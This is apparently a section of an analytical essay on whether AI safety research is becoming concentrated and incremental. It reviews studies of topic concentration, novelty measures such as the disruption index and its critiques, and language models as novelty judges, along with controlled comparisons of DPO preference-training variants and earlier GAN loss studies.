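AI safety research might be concentrated because all of computer science has become more concentrated. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread across these keywords, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

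The coefficient barely moved until 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. It then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Growth in the number of papers probably doesn't explain this, because computer science had been growing for decades while the coefficient stayed flat. AI's share of computer science papers also rose, from 40% to over 55%. So if safety researchers crowd into work on language models, many other computer scientists have done the same.

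Lu and colleagues also argue that each breakthrough uses up the diversity of ideas that the next one needs. They treat every noun as an idea, adding it to their count when it first appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years and dropping it after three years below that level. The count grew after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, and again after the transformer. Each time it later fell below the ceiling that a fitted growth curve predicted, and the shortfall was bigger after the transformer.

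This is suggestive, but it comes from very few breakthroughs, and the data since large language models arrived cover only a few years. Nouns are also a crude proxy for ideas. If researchers stop saying "entanglement" and start saying "polysemantic", the method could record the death of one idea and the birth of another when little except the name has changed. Lu and colleagues accept, much as Kuhn did, that converging on a paradigm can be efficient, but they worry about whether the field keeps enough other ideas alive to build the next one.

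Research topics can also grow suddenly. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tracked keywords in 80,814 papers at five AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" as a keyword up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

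The number of mechanistic interpretability papers at the conferences rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences were also growing, but the field's share of their papers still rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. A map from 2023 would therefore make the field look much less crowded than a map from 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether such surges were predictable. Their rule flagged topics that were new, growing fast, present at several conferences and not yet large. They set its thresholds using data up to 2021, then applied it to 223 topics in 2022. It flagged 71 topics, of which 19 at least tripled in the next three years. It missed 11 of the 30 topics that did triple, including interpretability. Flagged topics were about twice as likely to triple as topics picked at random, but most of them still didn't. Researchers can't tell from a topic's growth alone whether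 it will last or prove useful.

### Field size and established ideas

Publishing too many papers at once could slow a field's progress even if every paper is competent. Chu and Evans, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers interpret new papers by relating them to famous earlier work, which makes unfamiliar ideas harder to publish and notice. They also argue that so many new ideas compete for attention that none can spread gradually.

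The citation data fit this account. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is only 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year it is 0.74, so the most-cited papers tend to stay the same. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The predicted share of new papers that are disruptive falls from 49% to 13% over the same increase in field size.

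Large fields are often older, and a field may settle on its classics as it ages. Chu and Evans found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they say they can't rule out other causes.

AI safety is small by these standards. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025, which would put the field near the end of the scale where rankings change quickly and new work often displaces old. If so, size poorly explains any lack of new ideas in AI safety. However, safety papers share conferences and reviewers with the rest of machine learning, and the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 19,800 papers in 2025. A safety researcher with an unfamiliar idea may therefore have few colleagues and still face the overloaded reviewers of a large field. Chu and Evans studied whole subjects and large subfields, most of them larger than AI safety, so it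 is an open question whether the size that matters is that of AI safety or of machine learning.

### New ideas inside crowded topics

Counting papers by topic doesn't show how many are incremental, because a topic label describes a paper's subject, not how much it changes from earlier work. The count of 44 items under sparse coding would be the same whether each altered one component of an SAE or several reported failures that nobody expected. Khanbayov and Kurban found that research was concentrating on fewer dominant themes, but that new topics kept forming within them, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers.

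The 2025 catalogue lists 17 items on emergent misalignment, more than on most agendas, only about a year after the original finding. Many researchers took up the topic because it was new. If the compilers had sorted papers by technique instead of by agenda, they would have put much of this work under fine-tuning, where it would have looked incremental.

A field can spread its work evenly across 74 agendas and still produce only variants in each. Agent foundations is an old line of work with only ten items in the catalogue, and a paper on it isn't novel just because the area is small.

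Maps are also likely to miss some of the most original work. The catalogue's compilers say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone can already write a paper about. An early idea may exist only in a private document. Once it is public, a person or a language model has to put it in a category written with earlier work in mind. The catalogue has 39 items under "other interpretability" and "other evals", which could be minor leftovers or the beginnings of new agendas. Finding out would require looking at what each paper changed.

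## Measuring novelty from citations and text

Reading every paper to see what it changed is slow, so people who study science have built automated methods to estimate how far a paper departs from earlier work. Some use the paper's references and the later papers that cite it, some use its wording, and the newest use a language model's judgment.

No study appears to have applied any of these measures to AI safety as a field. The closest work covers AI in general. The measures still matter here because people cite them as evidence that all of science is becoming more incremental, and because one can predict where they would be wrong about AI safety.

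### Unusual pairs of references

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) introduced one of the best-known measures of novelty. The measure is based on the idea that new work usually combines existing knowledge in a new way. A program lists every pair of journals in a paper's references and counts how often each pair appears across the literature. Two large journals will often appear together whatever the subject, so the program also needs an estimate of how often a pair would occur by chance. Uzzi's team made this estimate by generating random citation networks, as Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Unveiling Novelty Evolution in the field of Library and Information Science*.

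Suppose two journals are cited together 12 times, while the random networks pair them 30 times on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The pair's score is (12 − 30)/6 = −3, which makes it unusual. A paper gets one such score for every pair of journals in its reference list. The median score measures how conventional the pairs are overall, and the tenth percentile measures how unusual the least conventional pairs are. A paper can therefore have a very conventional median and a novel tenth percentile.

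Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan proposed a stricter test in 2017. They counted only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs whose journals had little in common.

Either version would work poorly for AI safety because both treat each journal as a distinct area of knowledge. That is reasonable for journals of immunology and economics, which cover different subjects. But a safety paper mostly cites preprints and the proceedings of a few large machine learning conferences, which cover everything from robotics to learning theory. A paper that joined two distant ideas from the same conference would look ordinary. The emergent misalignment paper would probably look ordinary too, since it got a surprising result from a standard technique.

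### The disruption index

The disruption index, or CD index, uses what happened after a paper came out. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it in 2017, and *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes how quickly other researchers adopted it and proposed variants. The inputs are one "focal" paper, its references, and all the papers published in the next few years, usually five. The later papers fall into three groups:

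- a is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references
- b is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references
- c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

If a = 6, b = 3 and c = 11, the score is 3/20, or 0.15. The maximum is 1, when later papers cite the focal paper and none cites any of its references. The minimum is −1, when every later paper that cites the focal paper also cites its references, and none cites those references without it. The reasoning is that a paper that makes its predecessors obsolete will be cited without them, while a paper that extends them will be cited with them.

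A score near 0 can mean either that a and b are about equal or that c is very large. If the references in the example had been more widely cited, so that c was 41 instead of 11, the score would drop to 0.06 even though a and b had not changed.

*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) argues that the index measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles, rather than innovation in any absolute sense. This is narrower than what most people mean by "groundbreaking", and it makes a paper's score depend heavily on which famous work it happens to cite.

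On average, the index is higher for landmark work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) report in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the average Nobel-winning paper scores 0.131 and the average paper 0.040. Landmark patents also score about twice as high as ordinary ones. Comparisons between individual papers are less reliable. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero. But the first cites six earlier works and the second cites 452, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point out in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. A longer reference list gives later papers far more chances to be counted in b or c.

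### Whether science is becoming less disruptive

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported a steep fall in average disruption scores across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the fall at around 90% between 1945 and 2010. The result came up in congressional hearings and in a Trump administration policy paper on research funding.

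The average disruptiveness of papers can fall even if breakthroughs continue at the same rate. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists one study of 41 million papers in which the disruptive share fell from nearly half to under a fifth, while the absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same for six decades. A field like that would still produce about as many new ideas as it used to, but they would be harder to find among the many variants.

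#### Missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that most of the fall came from bad records. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the formula becomes a/a and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Older papers are more likely to be missing their references in the database. As record-keeping improved, these false 1s became rarer and the average fell.

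The original study included about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts that should have shown them, but they still counted toward the averages. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers with no recorded references against another database and found that 93 did have references. When they added a variable to the statistical model for whether a paper had any recorded references, the share of variation in scores that the model explained rose from 15% to 95%, and the estimated fall in scores between 1944 and 2011 shrank from 0.16 to 0.04. They found the same problem in a set of 1.7 million computer science papers, where the decline disappeared once they dropped the papers scoring exactly 1.

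*Nature* published the critique, along with a reply, in August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted it. Park and colleagues ran the critics' model on their own database, Web of Science, and still found a fall of 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. They also objected that a fifth of the works they could match from the critics' data were not research. The sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series, which have no reference lists. The reply's best point is that Web of Science held 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, and had recorded the references properly for 45 of those. The 93% figure is therefore good evidence about the critics' database but much weaker evidence about Web of Science.

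The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The critics still find a small but statistically significant decline in their own model, and the published version of their paper has a milder title, which says that artefacts "can partially drive" the fall. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, they add that their result doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The two sides still dispute whether the true fall is small or moderate. Outsiders can't easily check, because Web of Science is a commercial database and Park's team was not allowed to share its records. Curry and Waltman, who research how science works, don't take a side and see the episode as an argument for open data.

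#### Citation inflation

Petersen and colleagues have a different objection, which would apply even if every record were perfect. Reference lists keep getting longer. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. They rewrite the index as

CD = [(a − b)/(a + b)] / [1 + c/(a + b)]

The numerator lies between −1 and 1, but the denominator has no upper limit. Each later paper can cite the focal paper only once, so a + b grows roughly with the number of papers published, while c grows with that number multiplied by the number of references per paper. The ratio c/(a + b) therefore rises as reference lists get longer, which pushes every score towards 0 regardless of what the papers discover.

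They tested this on simulated citation networks with no innovation. Scores declined about as much as in the real data, but the decline reversed when they stopped the simulated reference lists from growing. They also compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with its longer, online-only articles, which were otherwise similar but had 39% more references. The online-only articles had scores slightly closer to 0, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. In 7.8 million real papers from 1995 to 2015, they found almost no trend after adjusting for such factors, and a slight rise from 2005.

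The simulation convincingly shows the direction of the bias. The last result is less convincing, because Wu and colleagues note that the steepest fall came before 1995 and that Petersen's team left out papers with fewer than ten references, where disruptive work may be overrepresented. Park's regression adjusts for the number of references, but it assumes each extra reference has the same effect, whereas in Petersen's formula the effect works through division, so some inflation could easily remain after the adjustment. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, weighted the index to allow for the growth of publishing and found that it had stayed near neutral for fifty years and risen modestly since 2000.

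Researchers also disagree about whether a fall of 0.082 is large. Park and colleagues compare it to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning paper, and liken it to moving a median paper to the 93rd percentile. Petersen and colleagues reply, in effect, that nearly all papers score so close to 0 that a tiny change moves a paper past most of the others.

#### Evidence from other measures and from AI

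Wu and colleagues, a team that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, collected 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness. The large majority reported a decline, but many used the same index or a close variant and would share its faults, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The studies that didn't use citations are more useful. They found declines in areas including cars, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints, although a decline in cars doesn't tell us much about research.

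Studies of AI research have reached conflicting results. One found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades. A third followed 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive and less novel work. This would matter for AI safety because companies employ many of the field's researchers, although unpublished company work could produce the same pattern.

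We can't assume that AI safety is part of a general decline, because the decline may be much smaller than the headlines suggested and AI may be an exception to it.

Funk himself said in an interview that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" (quoted in Curry, 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*).

### What the index would do with AI safety papers

The first difficulty is getting the data. Lin and colleagues have released scores for 49 million journal articles, but AI safety researchers mostly publish elsewhere. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* that open databases now cover conference papers well enough, and *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) applies the disruption index to such papers. Preprints are harder to handle because a database may list the preprint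 and the conference version as separate works and split the citations between them.

Forum posts are the worst case. A post on LessWrong usually has hyperlinks in place of a reference list. A database that included it with no references would give it a perfect score as soon as one paper cited it, the same error that Holst and colleagues found in old journals. Leaving posts out of the database distorts the scores of papers that build on them. In the earlier example, the focal paper scored 0.15. If one of its references is a forum post missing from the database, and two of the three papers in b overlapped with the focal paper only through that post, those two move to a. If five of the eleven papers in c cited only that reference, they disappear. The score becomes (8 − 1)/(8 + 1 + 6), or 0.47, about three times as high.

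Renamed ideas would also score well. If a paper on "polysemantic" neurons didn't cite the older work on "entanglement", any later paper that cites both counts towards a, as though the new paper had made the older work obsolete. The index can't distinguish a paper that has replaced its predecessors from one whose authors never read them.

Small variants have the opposite problem, because they cite something famous. A variant of DPO might have a = 5, b = 20 and c = 5,000, since thousands of papers cite DPO itself, and would score −0.003. A highly original safety paper that cites the transformer paper, as many do, might have a = 300, b = 100 and c = 100,000, and would score 0.002. The signs differ, but the scores are practically the same. If Lin and colleagues are right about what the index measures, the second paper scores badly because it didn't displace the transformer, which was never its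 purpose.

Most AI safety papers are too recent to score. More than half of the safety papers that Silva counted at leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 came out in 2025. Their five-year citation windows won't close until 2030, too late to inform funding decisions in 2026.

### New words and distances between texts

Text measures can score a paper on the day it appears, and they work on forum posts as well as journal articles. The simplest kind counts words or phrases that no earlier paper used. Nardo's imaginary glossary was a manual version of this. A looser kind measures the variety of words in a whole literature. Park and colleagues checked their citation results against both the diversity and the novelty of words, reasoning that discoveries that break with the past should introduce new vocabulary.

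New ideas often introduce new terms, but so does rebranding. A phrase counter would treat "polysemantic" as a new idea and miss an important result stated in old words, such as a finding that ten variants of a method perform alike. Yang and colleagues note more generally that changes in terminology may be only superficial innovations.

Embeddings are supposed to help with this. An embedding turns text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Shibayama and colleagues that embeds the titles of a paper's references and measures the distance between each pair. A paper counts as novel if it cites sources that are far apart in meaning. This applies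 Uzzi's idea to the references' titles instead of their journals, which makes it a better fit for AI safety, although it still needs a reference list.

One could also embed each abstract and find its nearest earlier neighbour. This would catch the renaming if the embedding placed "polysemantic" and "entangled" close together. But an abstract can be close in meaning to earlier work without describing a variant of it. An abstract about inoculation prompting would be very near other abstracts about fine-tuning on bad behaviour, because it uses the same words about the same problem. Inoculation prompting asks for the behaviour instead of avoiding it, but that difference could easily have little effect on the embedding.

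### Language models as judges of novelty

A language model can read a paper's abstract and explain how the paper differs from earlier work. Recent tests suggest that these explanations are much better than the model's judgments of novelty.

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas written by experts. Each idea comes with a list of related work and a human score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Models had to predict the score and justify it. Their justifications often used the same arguments as the human ones, but their predicted scores were poor. The best model got 17.2 out of 100 on macro-F1, which rates accuracy on each of the five scores separately and then averages the results, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common score. Random guessing would get about 20 if all five scores were equally common.

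The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none of them correctly identified any idea as "not novel". Their average error was only about one point, but this is weak evidence that they can judge novelty, since a judge who gives every idea a 3 is never off by more than two points.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) ran a similar test on the same ideas a few months later and got much the same result, with a best score of 17.1. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave a 1 or a 5, but the other models almost never got those cases right. Newer models may well do better, but the bias towards the middle does not look like a lack of knowledge, because the justifications were sensible.

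Models may also rate work higher when it resembles their own. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) took research questions from real papers and had models write competing ones. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel on every dimension, and favoured them even more strongly when comparing the two kinds directly. Human experts disagreed sharply and preferred the questions from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

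These errors would matter a great deal in an audit of AI safety. Critics say that much of the field's output isn't novel, and "not novel" is the one answer that the models in Schopf and Färber's test never got right. An audit that used such a model to judge, say, the 44 items under sparse coding in Arb Research's catalogue would probably conclude that nearly all of them were moderately original, whether or not the critics were right. The result would also depend on which related work the model was given. Schopf and Färber supplied a list for each idea, but an auditor would have to search for related work, and a search for "polysemantic" won't find a paper on entanglement.

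## Controlled tests of preference-training variants

Determining whether a new method works better than the one it modifies requires a controlled comparison, which even an accurate novelty score can't replace. Preference training is well suited to such comparisons because researchers have proposed dozens of variants of DPO. Two large studies from 2026 compared many of these variants.

### The DPO loss and three variants

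Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each training example has a prompt x, a winning answer w that someone preferred, and a losing answer l. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that a frozen copy from before training, the reference model, gives to the same answer. DPO measures how far training has shifted the model towards w and away from l:

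g = log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(βg)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so g is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, g becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

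The formula comes from the older method, in which a reward model gives each answer a score r(y). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the chance that people prefer w to l at σ(r(w) − r(l)). The main model then maximises its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give the algebra. For any reward, the best possible model satisfies

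r(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z

where Z depends only on the prompt. Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves σ(βg) as the chance that people prefer w. This is why DPO needs no reward model.

IPO keeps g but changes the shape of the penalty:

IPO loss = (g − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling however large g becomes, which can lead to overfitting. IPO instead sets a target for g, which is 5 when β = 0.1, and penalises the model for overshooting it. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO was designed to avoid relying on the Bradley-Terry model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows a drawback of setting the target relative to the reference model. If the reference model assigns l more than e⁵ (about 148) times the probability of w, the trained model can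 hit the target exactly and still assign l the higher probability.

SimPO drops the reference model. It scores an answer by m(y), the average log probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and asks w to win by a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β[m(w) − m(l)] − γ)

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reasoned that a model generates text from its own probabilities, without comparing them to those of an older copy, the reference model. They found that after DPO training, the preferred response had a higher average log probability than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. Dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% in one of their setups.

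ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in *ORPO* (2024), has no reference model either. It combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. If p(y) = e^m(y), then

ORPO loss = −log p(w) − λ log σ(log[p(w)/(1 − p(w))] − log[p(l)/(1 − p(l))])

The first term trains the model to produce w. The second compares the odds of the two answers, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

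IPO is an incremental variant in the strict sense, since it changes one component of DPO. SimPO and ORPO each change a little more than that, but they address the same problem as DPO, still train on preference pairs and use the usual tests.

Papers that introduce variants usually report gains. Meng and colleagues found that their method, SimPO, beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers. They also tuned the rival methods and found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the original. Researchers have an interest in their own method winning, so tests by other people are more informative.

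### Twenty methods on school mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each method. Only the loss differed between methods; the model, data and optimizer stayed the same. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score was the share of 1,319 test problems the trained model answered correctly. The table shows some of the results.

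| Method | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 19 comparisons would produce about one false alarm on average even if every variant were equivalent to DPO. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performed worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for changing the size of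 the model, and recommends plain DPO.

This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The standard deviation was 2.27 points across the DPO runs and 0.60 across the ORPO runs, so the standard error of ORPO's lead is

√[(2.27² + 0.60²)/5] = 1.05 points

ORPO's lead is about 3.9 standard errors. That would be convincing with many runs, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the test requires about 5.9 standard errors to reach a p-value of 0.0026. ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.2 points (5.9 × 1.05). A variant whose results varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about the same size.

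Li states in the appendix that the design had an 80% chance of detecting any effect of one point or more. This can't be right, because one point is less than the standard error. A variant that was truly three or four points better than DPO would usually not have shown a significant gain, so the lack of one doesn't rule out an improvement of that size.

ORPO's lead may still be partly or wholly luck, since the best of 19 noisy results tends to look better than it is. The choice of correction makes little difference here, because the milder Benjamini-Hochberg method also leaves SimPO as the only significant result. More runs would have helped much more than a different correction.

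### Repeated runs that were copies

A bigger problem is that many of the repeated runs were exact copies of each other. Changing the seed should change the order in which the model sees its training data, but Li discovered after the runs that the code had never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so the data came in the same order every time.

According to the appendix, all five runs ended with the same loss for 12 of the 20 methods. Copies of the same model should also get the same accuracy, because the test always takes the model's most likely next token, but the results give a spread in accuracy for all 20 methods. The source of this spread is unclear. The p-values treat it as variation between five independent runs, so they could be too high or too low.

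Li fixed the fault and retrained DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three working seeds each. SimPO was still far behind, at 38.7%. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and IPO's worst run beat DPO's best by more than two points. The same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between IPO and DPO, which is significant after correcting for the three variants Li retrained but not after correcting for all 19. These runs are the most trustworthy in the study, and if anything they suggest that IPO does beat DPO on this task.

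Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions did better than any of the preference-training variants, at 54.4%. School mathematics has right answers that a model can imitate, so it may not be the best subject for comparing ways of learning from preferences.

### Settings and model size

SimPO's poor result is probably due largely to its settings. Li used published defaults where possible instead of tuning each variant, reasoning that most users do the same. But the SimPO runs used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. To meet the margin, m(w) − m(l) has to exceed γ/β. With Li's settings, γ/β is 5, so the model's typical per-token probability for w must be about 148 times that for l. With β = 2.5 and the same γ, it only has to be 1.2 times that for l.

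DPO is sensitive to its settings too. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied β and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 84% of chat comparisons. The best settings improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst made it weaker. Good settings for one model size or dataset often did not suit another. Li argues that tuning was unlikely to change the overall result, but these findings make that hard to assume.

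Li also tested some of the methods on larger models, and the ranking changed. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, followed by DPO at 83.9% and IPO at 81.4%. Li used a less resource-intensive training technique at this size, but the choice of technique made little difference when training a 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that it didn't cause the reversal.

The evidence that SimPO ranks first at 7 billion parameters is weaker than the evidence that it recovers from its poor result on the small model. The 7-billion-parameter runs predate the repair, and the repeats for SimPO and DPO gave identical scores, so each result is effectively a single run. SimPO's lead over DPO is only 26 problems out of 1,319, and it depends on a strict scorer that only accepts answers in the expected format. Under a more flexible scorer, SimPO gets 81.0% and DPO gets 85.0%. SimPO therefore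 went from 11.5 points behind DPO to between two points ahead and four behind, depending on the scorer. That is still a very large change, so a ranking from a small model is a poor guide to the ranking at a larger size.

Formatting can greatly affect scores on this test. Before any preference training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with the strict scorer and 62.9% with the flexible one. A method could gain many points under the strict scorer just by teaching the model how to format its answers.

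### Results after equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) addressed the tuning problem in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight methods, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and tried at least six values of β for each, usually with several learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days, compared with about ten for Li's.

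Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave every method the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. ORPO's inventors had presented merging these stages as an advantage. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the original version of ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. With the stages separated, ORPO won 24.1% and DPO 23.4%. In this test, merging the stages, which was the main difference between ORPO and DPO, lowered ORPO's win rate, and without it the two methods performed about equally well.

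Most of the claimed advantages disappeared in the same way. Among the better methods, the winner depended on the model and the benchmark. ORPO did best overall on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Mistral 7B, IPO won on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO won on Arena-Hard, a harder chat test.

One difference remained, between "pairwise" and "pointwise" methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so their preference terms depend only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. The other four methods are pointwise and push the score of w up and the score of l down separately. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods won between 13.5% and 17.3%.

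There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the labels were unrelated to performance, the chance that all four pairwise methods would rank above the other four is 1 in 70. This gives a p-value of 0.014, the lowest the test can produce. The result would be weaker evidence if the researchers had chosen the grouping after seeing the results, but the four pairwise methods also ranked above the other four on Mistral 7B.

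The split was much weaker in models with 3 billion parameters. On an easy summarising task, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and on a harder set of chat tasks the results mostly overlapped. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on shifting the scores for a prompt up or down together. They think this matters only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and too little for either kind of method to do well on very hard ones. Some of their experiments support this, but it remains a hypothesis. It would fit Li's results at 1.5 billion parameters, which showed no pattern among families of variants and put one pointwise method, Cal-DPO, 2.4 points above DPO.

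This result partly supports and partly counts against the claim that variants add little. It shows something about how preference training works, and nobody could have found it without a collection of variants to sort into groups. But DPO was already pairwise, so someone who had used it since 2023 and ignored every later variant would have done almost as well on these tests.

### The earlier case of image generators

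Something similar had already happened with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs. After the first GAN paper in 2014, many others proposed new loss functions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested seven losses, two from the original paper and five newer ones, on four sets of images. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each loss on each set, then retrained the best version 50 times with different seeds.

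None of the newer losses consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original paper. With enough tuning, most of them reached similar scores, and a supposedly bad method could beat a good one if it had a larger tuning budget. Lucic and colleagues concluded that some published improvements may have come from extra computing and tuning rather than better algorithms.

Li cites this study as a parallel, but it also shows that the choice of loss can make a big difference on each set of images even when no loss is best on all of them. On celebrity faces, a variant called WGAN-GP scored 30 on a measure of image error, against 55 for the original loss. On handwritten digits, it scored 20 against the original's 7. Lucic and colleagues used a single network design and fairly small images, and warned that larger networks might reveal bigger differences.

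### Variants that appeared in 2026

New variants of DPO continued to appear after these comparisons. In *ξ-DPO* (May 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues replaced SimPO's β and γ with a single setting that researchers can estimate from their data before training. They first argue that SimPO is hard to tune. On one type of data, its win rate rose from 3% to 49% when they reduced γ from 6 to 1. A variant like this could save a lot of work even if its best score is no higher than SimPO's, but a comparison that tunes every method exhaustively would miss that benefit.

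*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, September 2026) proposes a variant of DPO that accounts for how strongly people preferred one answer to the other, information that DPO ignores. The best version won 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the data rather than the new formula, but learning to use such information is a reasonable way to improve a method.

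SimPO therefore beat DPO in the paper that introduced SimPO but lost to DPO in a paper that introduced something else. Both results could be correct, since the models and data were different. Even so, the paper that proposes a variant is weak evidence of whether the variant is better than DPO.

### Mathematics and chat scores as proxies for safety

These comparisons don't measure safety, which is their biggest limitation for anyone interested in AI safety. Li tested mathematics and general reasoning, while Gorbatovski and colleagues tested chat quality, summaries and mathematics. Neither study checked whether the trained models refused dangerous requests, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, or told users unwelcome truths. The chat scores are also only a proxy for quality, because they record which answer another language model chose. Meng and colleagues suspected that the Arena-Hard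 benchmark favours longer answers.

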